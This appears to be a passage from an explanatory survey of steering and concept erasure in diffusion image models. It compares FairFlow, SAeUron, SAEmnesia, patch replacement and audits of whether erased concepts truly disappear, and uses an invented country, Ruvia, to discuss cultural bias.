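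Simple subtraction had produced usable directions in the h-space of U-Nets, but here it had almost no effect on fairness. It barely affected image quality either, so the vectors may just have been too weak. Setting FairFlow's strength too high lowered the combined score to 0.336 and the MUSIQ score for those images from 0.670 to 0.551, so users can adjust the strength only within a limited range.

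The evidence on the other tests of a successful edit is mixed. FairFlow improved fairness on 50 complex scenes as well as on the simple prompts. On 200 unrelated captions, a combined score for quality and match with the prompt stayed at at least 94% of its original value. But that score is calculated for each image separately, so it can't show whether the person's pose or the background stayed the same. The bias tests also focus on occupations, so they provide little evidence about a prompt such as "a happy family".

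### When steering reaches what a prompt cannot

Steering can do more than shift a balance if a model can draw something that its users can't get by prompting. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) studied when this happens in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The dataset had 1,000 pictures for each of 54 combinations of shapes and colours, and the researchers could remove any pictures or caption words.

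The researchers measured how often each method produced the requested combination of attributes. To steer, they optimised a vector on pictures of the target until it helped the model denoise them, then added the vector either to the text embedding or at the bottleneck. With balanced data, prompting succeeded more than 90% of the time, and so did steering the text embedding. Steering the bottleneck became less reliable the more attributes it had to change. The researchers then made the data worse in several ways.

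The success rates of steering and prompting declined slowly as researchers removed training pictures with a certain attribute, until about 1% of the pictures had it. Below that, success rates fell sharply, though usually less for steering than for prompting. In one test, no training picture had a square in front, but many had one behind. Prompts for a square in front failed, while steering the text embedding worked more than half the time. For some other missing attributes, no method worked well.

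When the captions left out an attribute, such as the colour of the rear shape, prompting for it worked about as well as guessing. Steering worked better, but its average success rate fell below 30% when the captions named fewer than two of the four attributes.

In another dataset, the shape behind was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts couldn't separate the two attributes, but steering did so moderately well. Adding pictures of other blue shapes to the dataset quickly made it possible to produce blue without a circle, and also tended to help with producing circles in other colours.

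The weights didn't change during steering, so each success shows that some input can make the network draw the combination. But the comparison with prompting is uneven, because the steering vector came from pictures of what the prompt failed to produce. Steering is therefore least practical for subjects with few pictures, which is where people would most want to use it.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found similar patterns for gender and hats in photographs of celebrities. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they steered with 200 pictures per concept and generated a more accurate beaker, a person walking to the left and a rainbow in shades of grey. These are only a few examples, and nothing suggests that the 1% threshold applies to a model trained on billions of pictures.

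### From gender and race to culture

The DiffLens and FairFlow experiments both covered gender and race, and DiffLens also covered age. Chen and colleagues write that FairFlow's principle extends to "emerging cultural biases", but they didn't test any. The procedure could probably handle a culture, since it needs pairs of prompts, and "a wedding" and "a wedding in Ruvia", the invented country from earlier, would be a suitable pair. In *Where Culture Fades*, amplifying culture features made images easier to assign to a culture, so internal edits can change cultural content to some extent.

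Specifying what the edit should achieve is much harder. Both fairness scores need a short list of groups and a classifier that can recognise them. This works poorly even for race. Shi and colleagues point out that gender and ethnicity do not fit neatly into discrete categories and that an invented person has no actual identity, so evaluators have to judge by skin tone or hairstyle. They suggest this may be one reason their results on race were unstable. Drawing up a list of cultures would be even harder.

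The scores also need a target, and no experiment on a network can determine which target is right. An equal number of men and women is a simple one, although even that is a choice. For the prompt "a wedding", which names no place, a developer could give every country the same share, weight countries by population, or follow the user's location, and these options would produce very different pictures.

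Naming the country doesn't remove the problem. In the Ruvian example, 60% of real couples marry in white and 40% in red. Under FairFlow's formula, a model that matched those shares would score 0.8, while one that showed the two colors equally often would score a perfect 1.

Picking a country at random for each wedding image and steering towards it could make stereotypes worse. The images would cover many countries, but each might show only what the model links most strongly with its country. Every Ruvian couple might wear red, just as the features for Black people tended to produce short hair.

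Testing whether everything else stays the same is also hard, because people disagree about what belongs to a culture. He and colleagues could not compute the EPR for churches or dogs because they lacked reliable labels, and labels for cultures would be harder to agree on.

The results on coloured shapes suggest where steering might help. Pictures of Ruvian weddings may be rare and captioned "wedding" without the country's name, and red robes may nearly always appear with villages. If real models behave like the small ones, steering could separate the robe from the village, but would work less well where captions left out Ruvia. One could test this by learning a Ruvian direction from weddings, applying it to pictures of breakfasts and bus stops, and asking Ruvians whether the results look ordinary to them.

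## Whether erasing a concept removes it

Steering can make a concept appear more or less often, but sometimes a developer wants a model never to generate it, for example because an artist objects to the model copying her style. Retraining the model on filtered pictures would be slow and expensive, so researchers have developed concept erasure, which edits or controls a trained model to stop it from generating the concept.

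The usual test is to ask for the concept and have a classifier check whether it appears. Suppose the prompt "a horse in a field" now produces an empty field. There are three possible reasons:

1. The edit broke the link between the prompt and the concept. The word "horse" no longer leads to a horse, but the model might still draw one for the prompt "a racetrack".
2. The edit suppresses the concept during generation. The image network still starts to form a horse, and an added step cancels it.
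3. The edit removed the concept. The model can't draw a horse any more, whatever the prompt or the state of its activations.

The classifier gives a perfect score in all three cases. It also gives a perfect score to a model that draws only grey blotches, because these don't contain a horse either.

### Changing weights or switching off features

Two well-known early methods erase a concept by changing the model's weights. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) introduced ESD, which fine-tunes the image network with negative guidance. Given the prompt "horse", the network learns to predict the guidance formula's output at a negative scale. If the original network predicted 1 without a prompt and 3 for "horse", a scale of −1 would subtract the difference, 2, from the unprompted prediction and give −1, so the word now leads away from horses. One version of ESD changes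 only the cross-attention layers, and another changes only the rest of the network.

UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2024), calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without fine-tuning, much as Basu and colleagues calculated a new matrix for the text encoder. The new weights make "horse" act like some other phrase, while other words should keep their old effect.

Both methods produce a new set of weights that anyone can run in the usual way. Switching off SAE features is a form of steering, so it only suppresses the concept, which returns when the steering stops. But a developer can inspect the features before using them and can use the same SAE for many concepts.

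### SAeUron turns a feature negative

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, erased objects and styles in this way. They worked with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 kinds of object with 50 styles and comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them. The method has five steps:

1. They removed the cross-attention blocks one at a time. Removing a block called up.1.2 almost eliminated the style, and removing up.1.1 damaged objects the most. They trained one SAE on each of these two blocks, using activations from all 50 denoising steps.
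2. They gave every feature $i$ a score for each concept $c$ and step $t$:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu_i(t, D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t, D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(t, D_{\neg c})}$$

3. They discarded features that were almost never active or active almost everywhere, and selected one or more of the highest-scoring ones.
4. During generation, the program looks for positions where a selected feature is stronger than its average over all the sample prompts. There it replaces the strength $f$ with $\gamma\,\mu_i(t, D_c)\,f$, where the multiplier $\gamma$ is negative.
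5. The decoder turns the strengths back into an activation, the program adds back whatever the SAE could not reconstruct, and the next block continues as usual.

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength, $D_c$ contains activations from prompts with the concept, and $D_{\neg c}$ contains activations from prompts without it. The score compares shares of the total strength, as RIEBench does. For dogs, a feature for floppy ears would therefore rank above one for fur, which many other animals also have.

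Suppose the ear feature has an average strength of 0.5 on dog prompts and a strength of 2 at one position. A multiplier of −1 changes the strength at that position to −1, and a multiplier of −30 changes it to −30. Setting the strength to zero would be enough to remove the feature, and the decoder rarely receives negative strengths in training.

For styles, one feature and a multiplier of −1 worked for all 50. For objects, Cywiński and Deja had to tune the number of features and the multiplier for each object separately. The table shows how often the classifier no longer recognised the target, and how often it still recognised everything else:

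| Method | Style gone | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object gone | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

ESD and UCE removed the target very well but did a lot of damage elsewhere. After UCE had erased one object, the classifier recognised other objects only 39% of the time. SAeUron did best on styles, where it hardly affected anything else. When it blocked 49 of the 50 styles at once, the classifier still recognised the remaining style in 96.7% of images. On objects, SAeUron left about a fifth of the targets recognisable, and SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the target, did better than SAeUron on all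 three measures.

Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron works less well when a concept is closely related to others that should stay, or has no distinct look. They also acknowledge that users with direct access to the model could easily remove the blocking step. SAeUron is therefore practical only for a company that runs the model on its own computers.

### SAEmnesia gives each concept one feature

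An SAE trained without labels often splits a concept over several features, so a developer has to find out how many to change as well as how strongly. With seven possible multipliers and up to 30 features, this takes 210 test runs per object. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs to seven by tying each concept to a single feature.

They start with an ordinary trained SAE and use the SAeUron score to assign each object and style its best feature. They then continue the training with an extra loss for every concept that the prompt names:

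$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\log \sigma(v), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the assigned feature before TopK selects the strongest ones. The loss is 0.69 when $v$ is 0 and 0.05 when $v$ is 3, so training makes the feature respond more strongly to its concept. A second term penalises activity in general. A third penalises correlation between the object features and the style features, so that the feature for bears doesn't turn into one for bears in a particular style.

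The labels don't have to be added by hand, because they come from the prompts that generated the pictures. But they are coarse, since every position in a picture of a bear gets the label "bear", including the sky behind it. In the published examples, the feature still concentrates on the object. The training also made one feature stand out more. For flowers, the highest score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404.

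On UnlearnCanvas, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5% over the three measures for objects, compared with 82.3% for SAeUron. The SAeUron figure is a recalculation by Cassano and colleagues, who found an inconsistency in how SAeUron's public code computed the measures. Their correction may well be right, but with the numbers Cywiński and Deja published, SAeUron's average is 90.0% and the lead shrinks to 1.5 points.

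The preprint also calls SAEmnesia the best method on the benchmark, but its table leaves out SalUn, which averages 94.3% on objects. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, also titled *SAEmnesia*, makes a narrower claim, comparing the method only with earlier SAE-based erasure.

SAEmnesia's advantage over SAeUron was larger when the researchers erased nine objects one after another. SAEmnesia made the targets unrecognisable in 92.4% of images, compared with 64% for SAeUron. Recognition of everything else fell to 60.9% with SAEmnesia and 48.4% with SAeUron. Erasing many objects with either method was therefore much harder than erasing many styles with SAeUron.

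### Objects that an SAE can find but not cleanly erase

The SAEmnesia researchers applied the edit only during the last 25 steps when making their example pictures, to reduce visible damage. Three of them and two new colleagues studied the problem of damage in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026). They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained for SDXL Turbo, and G-SAE, a method from language-model research that uses labelled features.

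Steering pushed activation values outside their normal range. With each method's median multiplier, this happened to 28% of the values for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, 19% for G-SAE and 84% for SDXL Turbo. The activation vectors also grew from a normal length of around 100 to as much as 1,000. The later layers had never received such input in training, and many of the pictures came out with blank patches, ghostly shapes or no content at all.

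The researchers then used the SAE only to find the object. At each step, their program marks the positions where a feature for the object is stronger than average, along with adjacent positions. It replaces the vector at each marked position with one from a random unmarked position in the same picture. To erase a horse from a field, it would fill the horse's positions with vectors from the grass and the sky. The network computed all of these vectors itself, so their values are normal, and there is no multiplier to tune.

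The table compares both approaches on objects. A vision-language model checked the images for artefacts and found them in 1–2% of those generated without any edit.

| Features from | Edit | Object gone | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Steering | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
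| SAEmnesia | Steering | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | Steering | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 43.1% |
| G-SAE | Replacement | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo | Steering | 13.9% | 85.6% | Not measured | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo | Replacement | 14.4% | 86.1% | Not measured | 8.0% |

Replacement greatly reduced the artefacts in every case, but in the first two it made the object disappear slightly less often. The vision-language model probably underestimated the damage from steering. On a smaller set of images, most of the 18 annotators saw artefacts in 90.7% of the steered SAEmnesia images and 10.0% of those with replacement, while the model flagged 39.5% and 14.0%. In a separate comparison of pairs, people who had a preference chose replacement 95.5% of the time, though about a fifth of all answers rated both images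 as bad.

The results for SDXL Turbo provide little evidence about erasure, because the classifier still recognised the object in about 86% of the images with either edit. The low artefact rate for replacement therefore comes mostly from images in which nothing was erased.

The SAEs also located some objects better than others. With SAeUron's features, replacement reduced the artefact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it did not reduce the rate for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. Good detection alone is not enough, because information about an object seems to extend a little beyond the area where its features are active. When the program replaced only the marked positions, SAeUron's objects disappeared in 49% of images, compared with 85% when it also replaced the neighbouring positions.

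### Why steering works better in other tasks

Steering succeeded in RIEBench, D-Scope and the debiasing experiments, and much of the difference from these results probably comes from the task. To give a cat stripes, the network needs only a push towards stripes, because the cat is already there. To delete a horse, it has to draw something else in the same place, such as grass, and subtracting a horse feature doesn't provide that replacement. The RIEBench results fit this explanation, since deleting objects was the only category in which SAE features did not beat the alternatives. Erasing a style is easier than deleting an object because the objects remain and the network only has to draw them differently.

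The strength of the edit matters too. SAeUron needed a multiplier of only −1 for styles, but the range for objects goes down to −30, and for SDXL Turbo to −40. In Cassano and colleagues' example, weak multipliers leave parts of a horse in the picture and strong ones ruin the picture. The debiasing edits were much gentler. DiffLens multiplied its gender features by at most 1.5, and FairFlow rescaled each activation to its original length.

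Some of the successes may also be overstated. UnlearnCanvas counts a ruined picture as a successful erasure if the classifier can't find the object in it. When Cassano and colleagues added the share of artefact-free images to the average, SAEmnesia's score fell from 91.5% to 81.2%.

Their experiments on this benchmark cover only objects, however, so they don't contradict SAeUron's results for styles. They also don't prove that abnormal activations cause all the damage, because replacement both keeps the activations normal and gives the model something to draw. One could separate these effects by steering as before and then rescaling each vector to its normal length, as FairFlow does. If the artefacts remained, abnormal length could not be the main cause.

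Cywiński and Deja write that SAeUron adds back the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct, but the equations for it in *Look But Don't Touch* leave this part out. If the paper's experiments also left it out, some of the damage could come from poor reconstruction rather than the negative multiplier.

The case against SAE steering is therefore strong for using large multipliers to delete objects, but much weaker for adding attributes or changing a style. Even for objects, replacement is not clearly better than a weight edit. The best combination, G-SAE with replacement, averaged 95.3% over the three original measures, one percentage point more than the weight edit SalUn, and the comparison includes no artefact rate for SalUn.

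### Absent from the pictures but not from the model

SAeUron and patch replacement only suppress a concept, and prompts designed to defeat them can bring it back even while they are running. Cywiński and Deja reported that SAeUron was highly robust to such prompts. In later tests by Cassano and colleagues, however, these prompts reduced the share of images without the erased object from 84% to 34% for SAeUron and from 98% to 58% for SAEmnesia. With patch replacement, the shares after the attack were lower still, at 28% and 56%.

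*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possible effects of a weight edit, avoidance and removal. In avoidance, the edit redirects the model away from the concept, but the knowledge may remain. Removal makes the model unlikely to generate the concept at all, so it should fail to draw it even when the prompt still guides it there.

Researchers erased ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. On ordinary prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in at most 4.4% of images for every method, so this test barely distinguished between them. More demanding tests showed clear differences. ESD and UCE leaned towards avoidance, since the erased concepts often reappeared. Other methods, such as training the model directly to make the concept less likely, came closer to removal.

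The images a model produces in place of an erased concept give a further clue to whether the concept was removed or only avoided. Models edited with ESD tended to produce varied images, much as they would without a prompt. Models edited with methods closer to removal more often produced the same substitute each time, as one would expect if the prompt still steered them toward the old concept and they generated something similar instead. Lu and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. Some methods looked like removal in one test and avoidance in another.

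The methods that removed the target concept more thoroughly also did more damage to unrelated concepts. For the three methods that generally did best in the demanding tests, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52–60% of images, compared with 70–75% for the other four. A developer who chooses a method by how well it preserves everything else may therefore get one that removes less of the target.

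Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, made a similar distinction with SAE-Audit, an internal audit that compares a model before and after erasure. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, kept the cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not, and tested whether the edited model could still produce it. For objects such as cats and trucks, the concept reappeared in 21 of 23 object-method combinations. For painters' styles, it reappeared in 5 of 19, all involving Seurat, and never for Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner.

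A model can stop drawing a concept while keeping some capacity to draw it, and in these tests this was much more common for objects than for most styles. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, since the detector recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's pictures. Styles that did not reappear may also still be in the model, because the audit tried only certain interventions. Shi and colleagues found that other interventions could bring back some concepts that theirs had not.

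They also describe the main results as exploratory. The counts use the better of two versions of the audit, and some results on the test scenes had already influenced the audit's design. In a new test of cats after UCE, with everything fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 in the control. Detectors can also count a patch of cat fur as a cat. Human raters, however, saw a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 in the control.

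The main caveat is that the audit gives the edited model information about the concept from the original model. If a cat reappears, the edited model can still turn this information into a cat, but this doesn't measure how much it had retained about cats. Steering sometimes made the small models of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues draw an arrangement of shapes absent from their training data, so a model may be able to draw something with outside information even if it has stored nothing about it.

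This is also a problem for the strict definition of removal. Almost no erasure will pass if the test can give the model any amount of help, but a model that only avoids the concept will easily pass if the test gives none. Auditors should therefore report what information they supplied and ideally try the same intervention on a model that never learned the concept. If that model drew a cat just as often, the result would not show whether the erasure had left anything behind.

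### How much should disappear?

Even with a perfect test, someone would have to decide what to erase. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's related style. They leave the question open and add that current methods don't offer this much control. They also warn that people could misuse erasure to suppress culturally or politically significant concepts.

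None of these experiments erased a cultural association, and completely removing a stereotype would usually be the wrong goal. In the invented country of Ruvia, 40% of couples marry in red robes. A model that could no longer draw a red robe would stop exaggerating the custom, but it would also leave out the couples who follow it.
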